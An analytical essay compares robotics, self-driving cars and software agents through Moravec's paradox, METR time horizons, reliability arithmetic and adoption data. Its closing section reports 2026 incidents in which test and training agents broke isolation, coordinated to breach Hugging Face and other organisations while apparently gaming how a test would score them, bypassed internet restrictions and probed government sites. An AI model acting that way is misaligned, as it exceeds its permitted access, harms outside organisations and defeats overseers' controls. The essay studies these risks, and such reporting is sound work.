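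### Two opposite conclusions

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues that reasoning depends on the body. She opens with the self-driving cars that companies had promised for 2020 and blames such forecasts on four fallacies about intelligence. One is the belief that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines. She quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second. Mitchell replies that such tasks involve a great deal of unconscious perception.

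Mitchell also lists as a fallacy the idea that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites work in neuroscience, psychology and linguistics suggesting that people build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as the physical metaphors in ordinary language show. She concludes that machines will need the basic knowledge infants have of space, time, causes, objects and other people, and that nobody yet knew how to give it to them. She quotes Moravec's line about reasoning being a thin veneer, but stops just before he says that abstract thought is not all that difficult.

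Brooks compares machines with animals and children. In 2018 he predicted that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not arrive before 2048, and that one with a six-year-old's understanding of people would not arrive before 2050. Anyone who thinks AI must reach these levels in order will expect human-level AI to be very far off.

Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, draws the opposite conclusion in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*. He begins by correcting the evolutionary story. By his estimate, the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information, while recording the brain's 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, or 250,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to store our skills. Evolution can only have shaped the brain's layout, basic instincts and way of learning, and each person learns to see and move within one lifetime.

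On this account, people have their largest advantage over machines in skills that are both old and valuable for survival. A skill's age alone isn't enough, since computers exchange data far faster than people do even though animals have been communicating for a very long time. Erdil explains that communicating well helps an animal little when others of its species do it badly, so selection for it was weak until human culture took off.

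Erdil also argues that people misjudge difficulty because they call a task hard when the best people are far better at it than everyone else. Mathematics looks hard because a top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one. Walking looks easy because natural selection has weeded out poor walkers, so nearly everyone does it well. He infers that AI should take over a task sooner when the gap between typical and excellent people with the same training is wider. In December 2024 he expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, and the writing of novels and music early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. He called this picture speculative.

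By this rule, driving would be automated late, like plumbing, because most adults learn to drive adequately. We would then expect self-driving cars to arrive late in a world where AI does research early.

### What robots could do in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the industry's way of training humanoid robots would never make them good with their hands. Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots on large amounts of video of people doing chores, hoping that dexterity would emerge from the data as fluent language had.

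Brooks answers that the earlier successes of machine learning depended on engineers first putting the data into the right form. Speech recognition software cuts sound into short overlapping slices and splits each into frequency bands, using methods telephone engineers developed to preserve what a listener needs. Image-labelling networks have a structure modelled on the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text broken into pieces, of which there are about 50,000 for English, and writing was already a technology for storing language. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

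To show how much touch matters, Brooks points to two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks also thinks robots are learning the wrong kind of thing, because their training links what they sense at each moment to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He predicted that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

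Behind this lies a distinction that he has drawn since 1991. A situated machine responds directly to the world as it is here and now, and doesn't work from an abstract description. An embodied machine has a body, and its actions immediately change what it senses. Brooks gives an example of each combination:

| | Embodied | Not embodied, or hardly |
|---|---|---|
| **Situated** | A warehouse robot that steers around people and yields when someone grabs it | A robot face that talks and responds to a person's tone and movements |
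| **Not situated** | A robot thrown into the air that moves its limbs to stop itself spinning | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers |

He complains that companies train robots as if they were only situated, "just apps with legs and arms", and leave out force and inertia.

The distinction makes it harder to blame the delay in self-driving cars on their having bodies. A driverless car has plenty of inertia, but it does its job without touching anything except the road. It avoids most of what Brooks thinks is hard about bodies, and it was still years late. Some of the delay came from the difficulty of perception and of predicting other drivers. The rest came from the very low failure rate that the public requires of cars, and a program without a body could face the same requirement.

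Brooks's argument about touch was soon tested. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with him at Robust.AI, had just published a list of fifteen chores as a challenge for robots, and Brooks recommended it as a list of things any eight-year-old can do. Holson expected it to be a year or eighteen months before robots could do the hardest. Three months later, the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence reported its attempt in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). According to the report, the company's engineers adapted their latest model to each chore, mostly with less than nine hours of data. Their robots went through a self-closing door, used a key, washed a greasy pan, made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a sock inside out. In the company's own test, the average success rate was 52%, and the average was 72% counting the part of each task that a robot finished before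 failing.

The company's robots completed 11 of the 15 chores, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Holson told the magazine that he had "wildly underestimated" robots that rely on cameras. He had assumed that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, and these robots had none. A camera near the fingers records the rubber tips bending and the bread compressing, and the software infers the force from that. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

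Brooks had written that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough" for dexterity. That now looks wrong for chores that a two-fingered gripper can manage. His narrower criticism, of training robots on video of human hands, still stands. People produced the training data here by operating the robots remotely, so along with pictures it included a record of the robot's own movements, which video of human hands lacks. Cameras also don't help with reaching into a bag and finding the keys by feel, one of his own examples.

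Three papers report tests of the same kind of system, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *A1* (2026) compares simulated tasks with real ones. *LM-X* (2026) covers seven tasks on four real robots, with 20 trials per task. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) covers familiar and altered tasks, with ten trials each.

| Test | Setting | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, December 2025 | Chores from Holson's list, real robots | 52% |
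| *A1*, April 2026 | LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks | 96.6% |
| | Real robots | 56.7% |
| *LM-X*, August 2026 | Real robots that were rare in or absent from its early training | 73.5% |
| *Beyond Data Scaling*, August 2026 | Short, familiar tasks with one real arm | 92.5% |
| | Longer tasks under changed conditions, with credit for each step | 82.5% |

The rows show how much the setting matters, but they don't measure progress over time because each test used different tasks. The A1 model scored 40 percentage points lower on real robots than in the simulator, though some of that gap may reflect harder tasks, since it also scored only 53.5% on a second simulated test. In the LM-X comparison, an earlier Physical Intelligence model scored 36.4% after training on the same demonstrations as its rivals. The samples are also small. A robot that succeeds in 16 of 20 trials could have a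 true success rate from about 58% to 92%.

The best of these results has just reached what Karpathy calls the first nine, or 90% reliability, on tasks the robot had practised. Holson warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the Physical Intelligence robot fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

At a conference that Fortune (2025) covered, speakers warned against being dazzled by robots that do backflips, since many of them struggle with stairs or a glass of water. Brooks says engineers train such stunts for one particular floor. He also advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size humanoid while it walks, because it balances with powerful motors and its legs can swing hard when it falls. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, so a small robot that seems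 safe is weak evidence that a large one would be. Holson prefers arms on a wheeled base, which doesn't fall over when the power fails.

### The same months in mathematics

The best FrontierMath scores rose from 19% on the easier tiers in April 2025 to 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026. Physical Intelligence noted in December 2025 that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil.

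Michael Posa, a roboticist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in Penn Engineering's *Physical Learning for Robotics* (2025) that robots could not match a toddler's dexterity and that the gap between abstract AI and robotics was widening. AI is clearly further along in mathematics, but it is harder to tell whether the gap is widening, because scores on math problems and success rates at handling socks have no common scale. Robots also completed Holson's chores much sooner than he expected, just as AI solved the FrontierMath problems much sooner than forecasters expected. Someone who had concluded from Moravec's paradox that robotics would stand still would have been surprised by both fields within two years.

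### Reasons for the lag other than evolution

Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox mainly to missing data. The web is full of text, but little of it explains how to move an arm while scrubbing a pan, because people know how to do this without being able to put it into words. To test this explanation, the company took a model that had learned from images and text but had no earlier practice with robots, and gave it the same training on each chore. The model completed none of the chores and on average got 9% of the way through. The company has a product to promote, but the gap between 9% and 72% is large enough to be convincing.

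*On logic and generative AI* (2024) quotes a related argument from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun estimates that by age four, a child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, or about 17 megabytes a second. Erdil, by contrast, claims that today's AI systems learn from much more data than a brain does. The two estimates are hard to compare because the view of a room barely changes from one second to the next, so most of LeCun's bytes repeat what came before.

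A forecast of how long robots will lag depends on why they lag. They could lag for a very long time if a billion years of evolution produced abilities that engineers can't easily copy. The lag could be shorter if the problem is that nobody has collected the data, since a company with enough money can collect it.

Data from the physical world is slow to collect, though. A robot running nonstop at 30 seconds per attempt makes 2,880 attempts a day and needs almost a year to reach a million. Somebody also has to put the sock back after each attempt. A computer can generate thousands of proofs in a formal language at once and check them automatically. Simulators are meant to give robots the same advantage, but the results for A1 suggest that a simulator can miss a lot.

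How hard a task is to automate may depend more on how easily its results can be checked than on whether it requires a body. Narayanan points out that a chess program learns from millions of games with a clear winner, while nobody can give a program quick and accurate verdicts on millions of legal arguments. Legal reasoning requires no physical skill, so if this explanation is right, some kinds of pure reasoning should be slow to automate too.

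Some of the trouble is mechanical. According to Brooks, the gripper with two parallel fingers dates from the mid-1960s and is still the most common robot hand, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for factories. Better software would not have helped Physical Intelligence's robot with two tasks. Its gripper was too wide for the sleeve of a dress shirt, so the company chose an easier laundry task than turning the shirt the right way out. The robot could also peel an orange only with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

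A robot also has to carry its computer or stay connected to one. Brooks notes that the largest language models take up more than a terabyte of memory, which is far too expensive for the chips in a robot. A1 reduces computation by using a network that can stop before the last of its 28 layers and by producing eight steps of movement at a time. The need for computing power limits what companies can sell more than what the technology can do, since a laboratory can connect its robot to as large a computer as it likes, and laboratory robots still drop things.

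### A law of nature or a choice of problems

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026), Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox, and he doubts that there is a pattern to explain. Testing it would require rating how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Instead, AI researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. They ignore tic-tac-toe, which is easy for both, and spend little time on predicting hit songs or reading lost scripts, which are hard for both.

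A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for machines. Researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only ten that are easy for both and ten that are hard for both. Among those 220 tasks, the correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is −0.82, even though it is zero across all 400.

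This is a good objection to the paradox as a general rule. It is a weaker objection to how forecasters use the paradox, because they usually ask about tasks that companies are already trying to automate, such as laundry and mathematics.

Narayanan instead draws the line between closed domains with fixed rules and open ones where anything can happen. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which planned how to stack blocks and failed outside such closed domains. Narayanan suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to master, and he considers expert reasoning in law and scientific research unsolved. The FrontierMath results don't contradict him, because the benchmark's problems have definite answers that a computer can check.

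His distinction also separates some cases that Moravec's does not. Doing a backflip on a known floor and climbing unfamiliar stairs both take balance, but robots are much better at the backflip. Driverless taxis work in cities that Waymo has mapped, but no car can drive itself everywhere. The distinction is weak in that people can redraw it after the fact. For example, conversation seemed as open a domain as any until language models became good at it.

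### Where the paradox has been right

The clearest successes are in games and mathematics. Computers beat the world champions at chess and, twenty years later, at Go, though a person had to move the pieces for them. Erdil's forecast has done well on mathematics so far, and robots have not replaced plumbers. But chatbots could already write code and pass exams when he made the forecast, so part of it described an already obvious trend.

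Vision is the clearest failure of Moravec's paradox. Recognising objects is as old and as unconscious as any skill Moravec named, and machines improved at it abruptly in about 2012. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind that advance before *Mind Children* appeared, but lacked fast enough chips. Someone who used the paradox in 2010 to predict decades more of poor machine vision would have been wrong within three years.

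In 2021 Mitchell named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than people expected, and she put holding a conversation among the hardest things for a machine. ChatGPT appeared the next year, and Waymo reached its fifteenth city in 2026, but housekeeping robots are still demonstrations. Brooks admits that language models astonished researchers, himself included, by becoming fluent without any of the experience of the physical world that everyone had thought necessary.

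That seriously weakens the claim that a machine must first know what a toddler knows, but doesn't refute it, because a fluent system can still make basic mistakes about ordinary objects. The dialogue in *On logic and generative AI* describes Google's Gemini doing impressive intellectual work while missing obvious things about the physical world, though Gemini did better in a retest of the same two scenarios in May 2024.

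The order of events also fits poorly with the claim that driving is simply harder than reasoning. Waymo opened its first public driverless service, in one set of suburbs, two years before ChatGPT offered fluent conversation and almost six years before the FrontierMath result. Self-driving cars still cannot drive everywhere. Whether driving or reasoning is harder depends on how much of each is meant, so the delay in self-driving cars is weak evidence for either an early or a late arrival of powerful AI.

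Mitchell also applies her argument to worries about dangerous AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could go with any goal, and imagines a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines one that restores the climate by eliminating people. Mitchell objects that both scenarios seem to assume a machine with superhuman abilities and no common sense. She argues that human intelligence is closely connected with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and that it's "not at all clear" that these can be separated.

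Mitchell's evidence comes from humans, so it can't settle what is possible in a machine built differently. Software has since solved research-level mathematics without a body or a childhood, so at least one high-level ability can be separated from the rest. Bostrom's machine doesn't have to lack common sense either. It could understand that people don't want to become paperclips and make paperclips anyway. Mitchell says in a footnote that machines need humanlike knowledge to work with us in our world. That is a reason to expect clumsy machines to be less useful, but not a reason to expect them to be harmless unless serious harm requires the same knowledge.

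Erdil's reading doesn't show that AI is dangerous either. A system that excels at problems with checkable answers may still be poor at running a company or deceiving a government, and neither the paradox nor the FrontierMath scores can show whether it is. Narayanan thinks superhuman reasoning is a myth, but he still warns against taking comfort from the state of robotics. He argues that robotics could have a breakthrough like deep learning's in 2012, and that people who had counted on robots staying clumsy would be unprepared for the lost jobs and new risks.

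## Do software-only agents face the same barriers as cars?

A software-only agent is an AI system that pursues tasks through computers and networks, without a body. Programmers already use such agents to write and test code. These agents don't have to handle objects or see through rain, but physical problems like these only partly explain why self-driving cars were late. The cars also had to become extremely reliable, companies had to manufacture each one, and governments had to allow them on the road. Agents working in a company face some of these barriers, but agents that a criminal controls or that have gone beyond their instructions face fewer.

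| Barrier | Driverless taxi | Agent that a company uses openly | Agent acting without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Can kill someone within seconds | Often a failed test, sometimes lost money or data | Falls mostly on other people |
| Checking and retrying | No second try at a junction | Easy, until the agent does something it can't undo | Possible until someone notices |
| Copying | A new vehicle for each copy | A file to copy, plus computing time | The same, if it can get the computing time |
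| New hardware | Vehicles, sensors and depots | Mostly existing data centres | Mostly existing computers |
| Permission | State permits and federal safety rules | The company's managers, and extra rules in fields such as medicine | None |

Errors in office work usually do less harm than errors on the road. A car that misjudges a junction can kill someone, whereas faulty code written by an agent will often just fail a test. In the worst cases, though, a software error can affect far more people than a car crash, because a bug in widely used software can reach everyone who runs it.

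Agents can also check their work and try again. A coding agent can run the code, read any error messages and go back to an earlier version if a change made things worse. It loses this advantage when it does something it can't undo, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file.

Software agents differ from cars most in how easily they can be copied. Waymo needs another vehicle for every taxi it adds, and after seventeen years its fleet is around 4,000. A trained AI model is a file, so a company with one agent can start a thousand more as soon as it has the computing power to run them. That power is expensive. According to OpenAI (2026), its median researcher was using more than $600 of it a day on agents by mid-August, at the prices the company charges customers. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских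 задач* (2026), puts the figure at $1,500 in September and $2,400 in October. At the October rate, one researcher's agents cost as much as one of Waymo's Jaguars in about two months. But median use roughly quadrupled in two months with no need to build vehicles, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once.

Agents run on the same general-purpose machines as other software. A car has to carry its computer and power it from its own battery, so its driving model has to stay fairly small, whereas an agent's model can be as large as a data centre can run.

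Software agents also need less official permission than self-driving cars. Waymo had to get permits from California before it could charge for rides, and the state can suspend them, as it did with Cruise's. A company generally needs no permit to let an agent write its code, so the decision falls to its managers, who may be slow to decide. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, argues that a new record on a test of autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. But thousands of companies decide separately, so the boldest can go first, whereas a state regulator can hold back every self-driving taxi company in the state at once.

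### Vigilance and long chains of work

Paul Christiano, who lost his bets on self-driving taxis, doubts that reliability will hold back the automation of most work as much as it held back self-driving cars. He argues that driving is unusual even for people, because most of it is easy and what matters is avoiding a mistake in the rare dangerous moment. Drivers make one quick judgment after another and can't check them first, while software engineers can think carefully and write tests for their code. Christiano thinks that when rare moments matter in other jobs, it is more often because they offer an opportunity than because they risk a mistake.

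The usual reply is that errors compound over long tasks. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failure ruins the task, then the chance of finishing is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time and a 200-step task about 13% of the time. To finish the 100-step task 90% of the time, it has to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

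That calculation leaves out the checking that Christiano's argument depends on. If the same agent notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its uncorrected errors fall from one step in 100 to one in 1,000, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Some evidence suggests that agents are improving in this way. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has tracked the length of the tasks they can finish. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a METR paper, attributes the growth in that length mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

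Checks miss some errors. For example, an agent that has misunderstood what its user wants can write a lot of code that passes every test. Christiano's argument is therefore strong for most programming, where tests give quick results, but weaker for work such as choosing a research direction, where an early mistake may go unnoticed for months and waste all the work built on it.

### How METR measures time horizons

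METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks and records their times. It then has each agent attempt every task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon is not how long an agent can work on its own, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

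Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 3 hours. The difference follows from how quickly failure rises with task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so each doubling in length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The odds of failure are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 1 to 4 at the 80% horizon. Reducing the odds that much takes ln(4) ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 halvings in length, which makes the task about one-fifth as long.

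The drop can be larger for a particular model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%, a factor of nearly eleven.

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if the probabilities of success at each step multiply, as in the 100-step example, a simpler curve should apply, with the agent equally likely to fail in each minute of the task. The table extends both curves to higher success rates for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

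| Success rate | Task length on METR's average curve | Task length with a constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 20 seconds | 1.4 minutes |

Nobody has measured the values in the bottom rows. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But both curves suggest that an agent with a 50% success rate on two-day tasks would reach 99% only on tasks that take a few minutes. This supports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR replies that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success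 rates to do the same. If so, employers who need 99% reliability will eventually get it, but later than those who can accept 50%.

### Are agents improving faster than cars?

In July 2025, METR measured progress in driving and software on roughly the same scale. It estimated that the performance of Tesla's FSD software was doubling about every 20 months, while time horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months.

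Each extra nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. For a car, that takes 3.3 doublings of the distance between failures, or about five and a half years at Tesla's pace. For an agent on METR's average curve, a tenfold cut in the odds of failure on tasks of a given length takes ln(10) ÷ 0.6 = 3.8 doublings of its time horizon, or about 15 months if the horizon doubles every four months. On these figures, agents gain each nine about four times as fast as Tesla's cars.

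Part of that advantage may come from comparing driving on real roads with performance on tests, since only Tesla's figure came from ordinary use. Tesla's supervised software is a poor proxy for Waymo's. METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy for developers to train agents to do better on them, and it expects these tasks to be easier than real work. Performance also varied widely across software tasks. Agents that operated a computer through its screen had time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter than agents working on code or mathematics, though they were improving at a similar rate.

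The long horizons are also very uncertain. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The agent had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few remaining tasks could show the limit of its ability. METR later added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The human data used for comparison is also limited, since METR (2026) had actual human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks when it enlarged the set in January.

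METR's tasks also differ from most jobs. METR compares the times it records for humans to those of a new employee or a freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knew the project. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, the critic Nathan Witkin points out other differences that METR itself had listed. None of the tasks involves working with or against another agent, and very few punish mistakes. Driving punishes mistakes severely, so METR's tests largely leave out the feature that made reliability so important for cars.

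Witkin goes too far in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. An agent that can't finish a tidy task is unlikely to finish a messy one of the same length, so the graph at least shows a rising upper limit on the length of messy tasks agents can finish, although it doesn't show how far below that limit their performance on real work falls.

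METR tried to address some of these problems with new measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

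The agents did much worse where the work called for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. The agents were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Narayanan's view that machines improve fastest at work that is easily checked. They also limit Christiano's argument, since an agent can hardly check its own work if it can't tell good work from bad.

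### What happens when companies use agents for real work

OpenAI publishes how often its agents succeed at real tasks its own researchers give them. According to November figures reported by iXBT, the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run the models.

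In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam sees much slower progress in the same company's data. He estimates that the longest tasks agents can complete 80% of the time take about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour for unclear requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He says the lengths forecast from METR's tests are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR had expected some gap, because an expert who knows a project can be perhaps ten times faster than the professionals METR pays. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% figure grew far more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

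Both accounts can be right. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in the latest figures, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. If so, agents have become much better at long tasks but are still nearly as likely to fail at short ones. The curves are fitted to only two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie well outside their range. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, the history of self-driving cars would lead us to expect ability to rise quickly and dependability to rise slowly.

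According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the company's September figures show that its agents also needed human help at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That is broadly similar to Waymo's one assisted stop in about ten hours of city driving, though an hour of a programmer's work is not directly comparable to an hour on the road.

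In the wider software industry, AI tools have increased coding much more than the number of products released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that these tools raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

Suppose writing code makes up 36% of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so the same team can release about 30% more. Even if writing the code took no time, the team could release only 56% more. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, and extra coding activity may not mean faster work, but slow design, review and testing would be enough to make releases grow much less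 than coding activity.

Surveys of companies show a similar gap between use and profit. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue are expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that AI use among American firms in general rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census question. At that pace, AI use would take nearly five more years to reach half of American firms.

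None of these companies had to wait for a vehicle or a robot hand, so the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption. They also make it harder to attribute the cars' delay to physical obstacles alone.

AI companies may be an exception because they build the agents, know how to use them and can check much of the work automatically. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, but Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

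Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledges that the measure covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

An experiment that METR published in more detail gave a less impressive result. Volunteers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about $2,500 worth of human work. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from an advanced stage. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. At that rate, the larger gain would have cost people less than $4,000. Newer models may do better, and the easy improvements were already gone. But agents offered only a small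 advantage at best, even on a task whose results a computer can measure exactly.

### Does harm require reliability?

A taxi company needs its cars to succeed almost every time, but someone trying to break into a computer network may need to succeed only once.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that one model completed a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 attempts. That success rate would be unacceptable for a driver, but an attacker may need only one success. If an attacker can make ten attempts without penalty, and each has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the first failure alerts the defenders and ends the attack, the chance stays at 30%.

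Real attacks fall in between. Suppose each failure has a probability q of ending the attack. The chance of success within ten attempts is then 0.3 × (1 − r¹⁰) ÷ (1 − r), where r = 0.7 × (1 − q) is the chance that an attempt fails without ending the attack.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the attack | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

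Better detection protects the network more here than a modest drop in the agent's ability. If defenders stop an attacker after half of all failures, its chance of success is less than half what it would be if nobody noticed. Cutting the agent's success rate per attempt from 30% to 20% still leaves an undetected attacker with an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

The 30% is uncertain, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%. At 11%, an agent that could retry without penalty would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 69% of the time. A simulation also can't show how quickly a real organisation's staff would respond.

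The attempts may not be independent either. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's 50% time horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If networks are like that, an attacker who keeps trying the same well-protected one may never get in. An attacker who will accept any network can try ten different ones. If three networks in ten are vulnerable to the agent, the chance that a random ten include at least one of those is again about 97%. So the retry argument applies more to criminals looking for any victim than to someone targeting a particular bank.

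Defenders can also use agents, and can retry as freely when they look for weaknesses in their own systems. But they have to adopt the agents first and then repair what they find, and the surveys suggest that many companies will do so slowly. Slow adoption could make some kinds of harm more likely, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a hospital or a small firm to modernise. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that AI spreads slowly through ordinary businesses is therefore little reassurance about these harms.

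Reliability matters more for larger and longer plans. When a campaign must stay hidden for months, or needs many stages to go right in order, the risk of failure compounds and the agent has few chances to check for errors. It can test its own code in private, but it can't rehearse on the real victim without risking discovery. If each of 100 necessary stages had a 99% chance of going unnoticed, the whole campaign would stay hidden only 37% of the time. The sceptics' argument about reliability is therefore much stronger for such plans than for a single break-in.

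### The incidents of 2026

Slow adoption delays harm only if the harm comes from products people have agreed to use. In 2026, several agents reached real computer systems without authorisation while laboratories were still testing or training the agents.

In the largest known case, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models, between 11 and 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

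On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the company's decision to pause training to earlier incidents in which its agents probed US government websites.

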